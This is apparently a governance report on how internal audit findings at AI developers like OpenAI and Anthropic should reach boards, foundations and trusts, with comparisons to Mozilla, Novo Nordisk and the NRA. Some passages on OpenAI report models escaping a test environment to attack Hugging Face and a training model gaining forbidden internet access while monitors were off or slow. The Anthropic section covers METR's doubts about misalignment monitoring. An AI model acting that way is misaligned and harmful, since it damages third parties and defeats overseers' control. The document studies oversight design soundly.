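The Mozilla Foundation, a California charity, set up Mozilla Corporation in 2005 as a taxable company to develop the Firefox browser. The foundation owns all of the corporation's stock and chooses its directors. Most of the group's income comes from search companies, chiefly Google, that pay to be included in the browser.

The foundation publishes audited accounts that combine its own finances with those of its subsidiaries. The outside auditor therefore has to examine the corporation's books to give an opinion on the foundation's accounts, and the foundation's board receives the results when it approves them. A report on whether the corporation protects users' data would not reach the board through this process, because the accounts don't depend on it.

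The law leaves the appointment of a head of internal audit to Mozilla's two boards. As the corporation's sole owner, the foundation could reserve the appointment for itself or ask for a copy of every report, with no outside stockholders to object. Legal privilege would probably not be an obstacle either. Few parents of AI developers are sole owners, since developers have had to sell large stakes to pay for computing power.

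From 2020 until early 2024, Mitchell Baker was both chief executive of the Mozilla Corporation and chair of the Mozilla Foundation's board. An audit finding about the corporation's chief executive, sent up to the foundation's chair, would have reached the same person. The overlap is not evidence of wrongdoing, and having one leader for both bodies may have helped keep the company close to its mission. But in a group with this kind of overlap, audit findings about the shared leader should go to an independent director of the foundation whom the audit charter names in advance.

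### Novo Nordisk and the arm's-length owner

Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that makes Ozempic, is closer to a large AI developer. It is publicly listed and has many outside investors, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls it through a holding company, with about 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes. The foundation exists both to give the company a stable base and to fund research and humanitarian work.

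The Novo Nordisk Foundation leaves internal audit's functional reporting line with the company. Novo Nordisk's annual reports have described an audit committee of the company's own board that approves internal audit's charter, plan and budget. The committee must also approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of internal audit. Requiring its approval of pay goes further than the IIA's own requirements.

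The foundation depends mainly on the directors it elects, some of whom have been executives of its holding company. The directors can read audit reports as board members but must treat them as the company's confidential information. There are good reasons for this restriction. Other investors supply nearly three-quarters of the capital and could fairly complain if one stockholder received private reports on problems that would move the share price. The foundation also needs the company to earn money for its grants, so its interests mostly match those of the other investors.

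The foundation and the company's board became less separate in 2025. After a steep fall in the share price, the foundation wanted to change the board faster than the company's independent directors did. In October, the chair and six other independent directors, including the chair of the audit committee, announced that they would leave. In November, the stockholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, to chair the company's board as well.

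A controlling owner can therefore, within weeks, replace most of the people who oversee internal audit, whatever the audit charter provides. If the head of internal audit now took a concern about the company's chair to the foundation, the same person would be chairing the board that received it. An arm's-length arrangement lasts only as long as the owner wants it to, so an AI developer that relied on one should put in writing what happens to the auditors' reporting line if the same person comes to chair both boards.

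### The National Rifle Association

The arrangements at Mozilla and Novo Nordisk depend on someone on the audit committee acting on a bad report. At the National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun-rights group, the audit committee heard the warnings, but the problem continued.

Ostrower found that 21% of charities had bought or rented something from a board member or a board member's company in the previous two years. Among charities that spent more than $40 million a year, the figure was 45%. Nearly all of the largest charities that made such deals had a written conflict-of-interest policy, but only 66% had other board members review the deals beforehand, compared with 90% of the smallest.

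The NRA is a New York nonprofit, and New York allows such deals only if the board or an authorised committee finds them fair, reasonable and in the organisation's interest. A nonprofit that didn't get this approval first can defend itself by approving the deal later, but it must do so in good faith and before the attorney general starts asking questions. It must also record what went wrong and adopt procedures to prevent a repeat.

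In July 2018, members of the NRA's accounting staff took a memo to the audit committee, which consisted of NRA directors. The memo listed their main concerns, including conflicts of interest and payments to favoured suppliers. That September, according to the attorney general's later complaint, the committee approved a batch of deals with insiders after the fact. They included payments to directors and more than $1 million to a technology company whose head had a personal relationship with the NRA's treasurer, Wilson Phillips. The following spring, the NRA's president, Oliver North, pressed for a review of the group's very large legal bills, and he lost the presidency in April.

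The attorney general, Letitia James, sued the NRA and four of its current or former executives in August 2020. Her complaint described private flights, holidays and expensive clothes for Wayne LaPierre, who had run the organisation since 1991. She alleged that the audit committee approved what executives submitted and failed to investigate whistleblowers' reports. The NRA argued that it had already found and corrected its own problems.

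In February 2024 a jury found that LaPierre had cost the NRA $5.4 million, of which he still had to repay about $4.4 million, and that Phillips owed it $2 million. It also found that the NRA had failed to manage its charitable assets properly, had not protected whistleblowers as the law required and had made false statements in its official filings. Audit committee members were not defendants, so the verdict is about the organisation and its executives. In July 2024 the judge barred LaPierre from any financial position at the NRA for ten years but declined to appoint an outside monitor.

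The NRA had an outside auditor, an audit committee and employees willing to write down what was wrong, so another written policy would probably have changed little. The accounting staff had nowhere else to go inside the organisation, because the committee's members sat on the board, which was the NRA's highest body. They had to depend on the attorney general, who sued two years after the memo, when much of the money was already gone.

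The NRA scandal is the best real example of the argument against a single recipient. A controlling body that received the memo in July 2018 could have asked the committee about the deals before September, but it might not have. The NRA's own board had 76 members and the power to intervene, yet most of them went along with LaPierre for years. One scandal also can't show how often audit committees bury findings, because committees that do their job don't attract lawsuits.

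### Which practices an AI developer can borrow

The membership rules are the easiest to adopt because they don't depend on ownership or size. California's ban on financial interests would be particularly useful at an AI developer, where a foundation director may hold shares in the company, a cloud provider or a chipmaker. Its limit on finance committee members could be adapted so that directors who approve model releases make up less than half of the committee that receives findings about those releases, and none of them chairs it.

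New York's procedure for people with an interest in a matter would work just as well at an AI developer. When auditors report that the chief executive misled the board about a safety test, the directors need to hear the chief executive's side and then discuss the matter without the chief executive present. New York also requires directors to ask the outside auditor whether anyone limited its access and where it disagreed with management. The same questions would work for internal auditors who have examined a model's release.

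The University of California's shared control over local audit directors is a precedent for Halden Foundation's right to object to a dismissal. The Regents can order such an arrangement, but Halden would need a contract or a clause in the company's certificate.

A single audit committee for the whole group depends heavily on the parent owning all of the subsidiary. Mozilla's foundation could see everything its corporation's auditors write without treating any other investor unfairly. Once a developer has outside stockholders, each report to the parent raises questions of confidentiality, share trading and legal privilege under company and securities law, and a listed developer needs its own audit committee anyway. Novo Nordisk's arrangement suits that situation better, but an AI developer's controlling body also needs a direct right to the findings that concern the mission, even if it leaves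 everything else to the company. Novo Nordisk's foundation loses little by staying at a distance because it wants roughly what the other investors want. An AI developer's controlling body exists for the times when the mission and the investors' interests conflict, and it can't rely on the company's directors to pass on bad news then.

Other practices work only for small organisations. New York lets a charity's independent directors do the work of an audit committee without forming a separate one, which is sensible for a theatre with a budget of $2 million. At a frontier developer, the full board would have little time to read an audit of how the company protects its model weights.

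An annual audit timetable suits financial risk but few other risks. Accounts cover a fixed year and follow an agreed accounting standard, so an auditor can check them months later and the charity can correct them. An AI developer may release several models in a year, and its safety tests follow no equivalent standard. Nor could a court retrieve stolen model weights in the way it could order LaPierre to repay money. A controlling body that adopts a charity's audit calendar should therefore add a rule for urgent findings, with a deadline in days and a named person who must read them.

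## Choosing the reporting line at OpenAI

Like the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the OpenAI Foundation controls a company in which other investors own most of the stock. Unlike the invented Halden Foundation, it has a committee that can stop the company from releasing a product, so it is a more useful place to send safety findings. But most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so its board is less independent than Halden's.

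### The attorneys general's terms

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation will receive more stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

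The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates critical of the restructuring, noted in November 2025 that the Foundation's right to remove directors is not exclusive. Someone else can therefore apparently dismiss a director, but only the Foundation can choose the replacement.

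The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a list of commitments. The fullest list is in the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The memorandum keeps the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) within the Foundation, with authority over how the whole group develops and releases models. The SSC can require safeguards and halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also sign a contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

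On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' returns. The balancing duty of an ordinary PBC therefore doesn't apply. This gives auditors an unusually firm criterion. For example, if a board paper about a model's safeguards includes a revenue forecast, they can ask why it was included.

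The SSC's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all board and committee meetings. The chair also receives whatever the company regularly shares with its board, plus any other safety information the board gets. The company must lend staff and other resources to the Foundation free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

### Nine of eleven directors

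The Foundation had eight directors in October 2025, and all except the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, also joined the company's board. OpenAI said it did this to avoid "fragmented governance". David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board and to the SSC. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

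| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | On the Foundation's board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | Kolter |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | Kolter |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | Kolter and Christiano |

If nobody has left, all nine of the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's eleven-member board. Suppose the auditors find that the company's directors ignored a warning, and report this to the Foundation. Kolter and Christiano, the only Foundation directors who are not on the company's board, would need the votes of at least four of the directors criticised in the finding to reach a majority.

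The earlier illustration, in which two bodies both bury a report one time in a hundred, assumed that they decide independently. With this much overlap, the figure would be much closer to one in ten. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, also worries about motive, because she thinks it is hard for directors who serve on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

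OpenAI has a point about fragmentation, though. Halden Foundation's directors knew little about the company and met too rarely to act on a finding. Shared directors see everything the company's board sees, and they can order a fix the same day. The overlap is a serious problem only when the directors are the subject of a finding, or when management has withheld information from all of them.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a promise to have at least two Foundation-only directors within a year. Christiano's appointment fulfilled it about seven weeks early. California's wording, however, calls for a "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. That might mean someone who was already on that board in October 2025, in which case one of the shared directors should have left the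 company's board.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will stay out of OpenAI matters in the government job, so the conflict doesn't limit his work on the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He would therefore likely be very receptive to an auditor's bad news.

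The shared directors must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, which is slightly odd because it covers when directors should put the Foundation first.

### What OpenAI discloses about audit

The California memorandum requires the company to have an Audit & Risk Committee made up entirely of independent directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation of the committee's existence or membership. The company's board decides which of its directors are independent. Altman is the only OpenAI executive on the board, but Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

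Neither attorney general's terms mention internal audit, and OpenAI's page on its structure doesn't either, so it is unclear from these documents whether OpenAI has internal auditors, who leads them and whom they report to. The terms also don't mention an audit committee at the Foundation, although California's charity law would require one once the Foundation's own revenue passes the threshold. OpenAI has not published the contract behind the SSC's approval right or the agreement under which the company lends staff to the Foundation.

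A stock market listing would make some of this public. In June, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had confidentially filed a draft prospectus and had not decided when to list. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported a valuation of $852 billion. A public prospectus should name the audit committee's members.

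After a listing, the federal rules on audit committees would allow some of the shared directors to join the company's committee. Kolter and Christiano, the two with the most distance from the company, would be ineligible because they aren't on its board.

### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the SSC oversees the decision. As Stokel-Walker explains, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough.

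The Safety Advisory Group is therefore part of the second line. Nobody in this chain has the job of checking that the group saw all the test results, or that what the leadership told the SSC matches the files. The SSC could ask about both, but its members are part-time directors.

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the SSC had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. This partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, or why.

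The committee has also become more independent of management. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its members included Altman, who was therefore reviewing his own company's safety decisions. He left the committee that September, when Kolter became chair.

Auditors at OpenAI would have two safety policies to test the company against. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, was written to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the *Preparedness Framework*, which also covers models that only staff use and includes a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability. A company audit committee that worried mainly about SB 53's penalties might have the auditors test compliance with only the newer policy, leaving the stronger commitments in the *Preparedness Framework* unchecked.

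Some of the criteria were missing. By September 2026 OpenAI had rated its Astra model as critical for cyberattack capability, but had not yet updated the *Preparedness Framework* to set out the safeguards a critical model needs. An auditor can't test whether staff followed a rule that doesn't exist, but can tell the board that it is missing before a model reaches the critical level.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, moves the decisions earlier. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model enters the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the policy. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them. OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls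 short. Auditors therefore have more than one safety review to examine, and since the advisory group only "may" check a decision, they would want to know how often it does.

OpenAI also reported that a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, a figure that auditors could test. But on 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access, and the monitoring system took up to 15 minutes to detect it. A person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. A faster off switch would have saved very little of that time. The auditors should measure the whole interval from the model's first forbidden action to the halt, because people spend most of it deciding what to do.

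Other recent measures would give internal auditors useful material. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, and auditors could check the evidence in that documentation. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These organisations are better qualified than most auditors to judge a model, but a permanent internal audit function could follow up and tell the directors whether managers fixed what the assessors found.

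### What the board did not know in November 2023

The six-person nonprofit board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 governed all of OpenAI. Three members were insiders: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that Altman told the board a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. The book also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4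 in India without the panel's approval, and that the outside directors heard about it only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board and reported in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The findings can be reconciled with Toner's account, because a director can stop trusting someone's reports about safety approvals without believing that the product is dangerous.

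Sutskever's October 2025 testimony in the Musk lawsuit shows how weak the directors' evidence was. He had written them a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Most of its screenshots came from one colleague, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

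Internal audit could have helped with much of this. Comparing what the chief executive told the board with the safety panel's records is a routine audit test, and it would have produced dates and documents instead of screenshots. A review of executives' outside interests should have turned up the startup fund. Auditors probably would not have told the board about ChatGPT before its launch, because announcing launches isn't their job.

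Better evidence might have mattered most early in 2023, when the directors could still have taken a step milder than dismissal, such as requiring written proof of every safety approval. But the evidence would have had to reach the outside directors. Heads of audit usually reach the board through its chair or the audit committee's chair, and OpenAI's board chair was then the company's president. Today's chair, Bret Taylor, is not an executive, but he chairs both boards.

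### The company's audit committee alone

Under the conventional design, internal audit would report functionally to the Audit & Risk Committee alone and send it every finding. This suits a company preparing to list. The committee's members sit on the board that can order a fix or dismiss an executive, and there is no obvious reason to send a revenue audit anywhere else.

However, the SSC would have to learn about safety failures second-hand. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on those tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish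 whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures.

Under this design, if internal auditors had examined the test environments in June and found the monitors off, they would have told the Audit & Risk Committee, perhaps at its next quarterly meeting. No model was up for release, so nothing would have prompted the SSC to ask.

Under this design, Kolter would not hear the finding until the committee met. His right to attend every committee meeting is the best defence of the design, but as an observer he has no vote. The memorandum entitles him to the information that the company shares with its board, which may not include a report that stops at a committee. The public terms give these rights only to the SSC's chair, so it is unclear how much Christiano would receive. The company could send both men every safety report, but that would be a different design.

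### A Foundation committee alone

Internal audit could instead answer only to the SSC. This would work better at OpenAI than at Halden, whose foundation could act only by replacing directors. The SSC can require safeguards itself, during development as well as at release, so it could have insisted on working monitors in June.

However, the SSC has no capacity for the extra work. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive as of September 2026. The SSC's part-time directors would also have to approve audits of payroll and revenue, which have little to do with the committee's purpose. The company's directors would lose findings they need to fulfill their own duty of oversight.

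The Foundation would do better to hire its own staff than to borrow them from the company. Defenders could reply that it can get staff whenever it wants, because the company has to supply them free and the Foundation's board has the final say. But an auditor on loan from the company will be careful about criticising the people who decide on the next promotion. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, and a team of ten at $500,000 each would cost 0.5% of that.

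Lack of money is therefore a weak excuse. The harder problem may be how the Foundation's leaders see its role. At the trial in May 2026, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so it would be unfair to read too much into his words, but leaders who see the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker are unlikely to build an audit department.

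### The audit committee, with safety findings going directly to the SSC

Under the third design, the Audit & Risk Committee controls the internal audit charter, plan and budget and appoints the chief audit executive, while safety and security findings go to the SSC on the same day. In the June example, the committee could have told managers to turn the monitors on, and the SSC could have required it if the committee had hesitated.

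The direct line adds only two independent readers, Kolter and Christiano, because every other member of the SSC also sits on the company's board. But neither has a duty to the company's stockholders, and one of them runs the SSC's meetings, so they can put a finding on the agenda and ask the auditor to explain it without executives in the room. The few outside directors who had a memo of screenshots in November 2023 would have been in a much stronger position with documents.

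A more practical worry is that OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" matter, although the phrase determines both when directors must ignore profit and what the SSC may approve. Relevant findings could therefore be missed. The server crash of 4 July looked like a reliability problem, and OpenAI began to treat it as a security incident only the next day. As at Halden AI, the chief audit executive should decide which findings qualify and send the SSC any that are doubtful.

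The SSC also makes decisions, so some audit findings will concern its own work. For example, it might approve a release after reading an incomplete summary. Those findings should go to the Audit & Risk Committee, and findings about that committee should go to the SSC. This works only if nobody sits on both committees. OpenAI has enough directors to keep them separate, since eight of the nine shared directors are not executives. Three could serve on the Audit & Risk Committee, leaving five available to join Kolter and Christiano on the SSC.

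This design is the best of the three, and OpenAI could adopt it without amending its certificate of incorporation. The company can't change its corporate governance guidelines without the Foundation's written approval, so the guidelines are a good place to record the SSC's right to receive findings. They could also require the Foundation's consent before the company dismisses the chief audit executive. The Foundation's board should delegate that decision to Kolter and Christiano, because the shared directors could otherwise outvote them on it too. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant governance changes, which might discourage the two boards from quietly removing these protections together.

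### Dealings between the Foundation and the company

None of the three designs specifies who should read an audit of dealings between the Foundation and the company, where their interests differ most. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain observed that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seemed to be paying for their memberships with company funds, and asked whether the Foundation was buying something that OpenAI's company would otherwise have bought.

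The Foundation owns 26% of the company. If it pays $100 million for a programme that the company would have funded anyway, the company saves $100 million, but only $26 million of that benefits the Foundation through its shares. The other stockholders gain $74 million at the Foundation's expense. Free services from the company have the opposite effect, because the Foundation receives the full benefit and the other stockholders bear 74% of the cost.

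A company audit committee would tend to look harder at the free services, while a Foundation committee would look harder at the grants. But at OpenAI, the same nine people act for both sides of every deal between the two. California's charity rules may already bar directors who own OpenAI stock from a Foundation audit committee, because the company does business with the Foundation. Every company director also has a duty to the Foundation, so the investors who own the other 74% of the company have no director whose duties are only to the company.

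Reports on these dealings should go to the Audit & Risk Committee and to Kolter and Christiano at the same time. An outside firm should value the larger transactions. The Foundation could also appoint a company director who does not sit on the Foundation's board. The attorneys general's terms allow this, and that person would be the natural chair of the Audit & Risk Committee.

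## Choosing the reporting line at Anthropic

At OpenAI, a report about the company's directors would go to a Foundation board made up mostly of those same directors. At Anthropic, no member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust sits on the company's board, so trustees could read a finding about the directors without being its subject. But unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trustees can't halt a release, and they act mainly by choosing directors. Whoever designs the reporting line has to judge how useful it is to inform trustees who have so little direct power.

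### Who elects the board

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, two of which have only one share each. The trust holds the one Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the one Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of every director the trust doesn't pick. The public buys Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes.

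In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who held each of the seven board seats in early October, shortly before the listing.

| Directors in October 2026 | Who chose them | Who elects those seats after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (president) | Common stockholders | Class F and Class A together, so in practice the founders |
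| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred stockholders | Class F and Class A together, so in practice the founders |
| Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacant seat | The trust | The trust |

The founders control their three seats only while a majority of them agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes.

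In October, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. The trust had the right to elect four of seven directors, but the trustees had not replaced Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, who had resigned in May. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so the trust's directors could have lost a vote because of the vacancy.

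### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company.

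Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. Still, a trustee who might want to work for the chief executive is a poor choice to review audit findings about that executive. Anthropic could bar trustees from taking a job at the company for, say, two years after they leave the trust.

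The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks. Giving this advice makes them less independent, as it does a chief risk officer. A trustee who recommended a launch should stay out of the discussion when the auditors report on it.

The trustees' expertise is another difficulty. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the prospectus, argues that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The four trustees' careers support this view, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have. Stubbs has at least written about one problem that auditors will face. AI models can give different answers to the same question, so an auditor who reruns a safety test may get a different result even if nobody has done anything wrong.

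Whether trustees would need a technical adviser depends on the finding. They would need one to judge whether a test for deception was any good, but not to understand a finding that staff ran the test a week after the launch.

### Who can overrule the trust

An audit report to the trustees is less useful if someone can abolish the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written while the trust agreement was secret, raised the possibility that stockholders could overrule, change or end the trust. It also expressed doubt that the trust was choosing directors on schedule, and about 75% confidence that Anthropic had announced Kreps's appointment partly to pre-empt criticism.

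The suspicion about stockholders had some basis. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it didn't publish the percentages. loops later found no such provision in the certificate of incorporation. The certificate required the trust's consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock, so any override had to be in the trust agreement.

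Four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and its terms undisclosed. The company then filed the trust agreement as Exhibit 99.1 and the founders' agreement as Exhibit 99.2 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so the complaint about secrecy no longer applies.

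The complaint that the trust is weak still applies. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which has no economic value and votes only on a few matters. Anyone who leaves for a competitor loses the stock, so most voters would still work for Anthropic or at least be on good terms with it.

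The founders, who could start an override, include the chief executive and the president, whose conduct the auditors may have to report on. The trust's early critics worried about a different danger, investors who wanted more profit. Employees could refuse to go along with the founders, but in November 2023 OpenAI's staff rebelled on behalf of their chief executive, against a board that had lost confidence in him.

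A reporting line to the trustees would therefore be most useful when a few executives have hidden something from everyone else. Staff who learn that their managers misled them have less reason to vote against the trustees. If the founders and staff all think the trustees are wrong, an audit report is unlikely to save the trust.

The company has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share ends up with a holder who isn't bound by Anthropic's mission. The directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story about the filing. Audit findings shouldn't go to such a holder, so any right to receive them should belong to the trust by name and lapse if the share passes to another holder.

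### The board's committees

The same Reuters story describes a safety and risk committee of two directors. Narasimhan is chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell is a former White House official who was earlier chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. The trust fills both of their seats. Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director.

Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the nominating committee. This is allowed because Anthropic is a controlled company. At most companies, the nominating committee recommends who sits on the other committees. If Anthropic's does too, she helps pick the directors who oversee the auditors. She could recuse herself from those decisions, or the directors elected by the trust could make them alone.

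She also chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A head of audit who took a finding about the chief executive to the chair would be reporting it to another executive, who is also the chief executive's sister. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in 2023, when its president chaired the board. Anthropic's auditors should go to the chair of the audit committee or to Hastings instead.

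Reuters does not describe the audit committee or mention internal auditors. The committee can't include either of the Amodeis because they are executives. In October that left four possible members: Razavi, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Razavi's venture capital firm, Spark Capital, has invested in Anthropic, but this would disqualify her only if the firm counts as controlling the company.

A full audit committee has three members. There are only four outside directors, and two of them, Liddell and Narasimhan, make up the safety and risk committee, so at least one of them would have to serve on both committees. Filling Kreps's old seat would let the two committees have entirely separate members. Nasdaq's one-year grace period gives the trustees time to find someone who can read accounts, or someone who knows AI safety and could replace Liddell on the safety and risk committee so that Liddell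 could move to the audit committee.

Complete separation isn't obviously better, because a shared member can tell each committee what the other is doing. However, when one committee has to consider a finding about the other, the shared member would be judging their own work. That director can withdraw from the discussion, but this would leave a committee of two with one person.

### What the trustees are told

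The trust has a right to advance notice of certain company actions. loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares as examples. A 2023 article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance already listed advance notice among the Class T share's powers.

The Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz says the trust can stop important decisions. The notice rights make that possible only indirectly. The trustees hear about a planned transfer, talk to the directors they elected, and hope those directors vote against it. The directors owe their duties to the company and can disagree with the trustees.

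Notice of planned actions also doesn't cover most of what auditors find. Nobody plans for a monitoring system to fail or a safety test to run late, so the trustees would get no advance notice of either.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses and limits the risks of its models, gives the trustees more rights. Under the October 2024 version, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer concluded that a model had not reached a dangerous level of capability and could go ahead, they had to share the decision and the underlying report with the board and the trust before proceeding. The board also had to consult the trust before changing the policy. Anthropic now publishes broader risk reports, and the trust can demand an outside review of them.

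Under the 2024 version, by contrast, staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who investigated and regularly updated the board on serious cases. Reports about the officer went to one or more directors. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the seven co-founders.

All of this information comes from management. The executives who decide that a model is safe also write up the reasons, and the officer responsible for the policy summarises how well people have followed it. The trustees' right to demand an outside review only partly solves this, because they need a reason to think a particular report deserves one.

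### What METR saw

METR's reviews in the autumn of 2026 show how much a reviewer's conclusion can depend on access. In October, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend) was low for its models.

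METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

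The reason for a low risk rating should matter to the trustees as much as the rating itself. Risk may stay low when the company builds a stronger model if the safeguards are what keep it low, but if it is low because the models are limited, the rating has to be reconsidered with each new model.

New models also brought larger improvements. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

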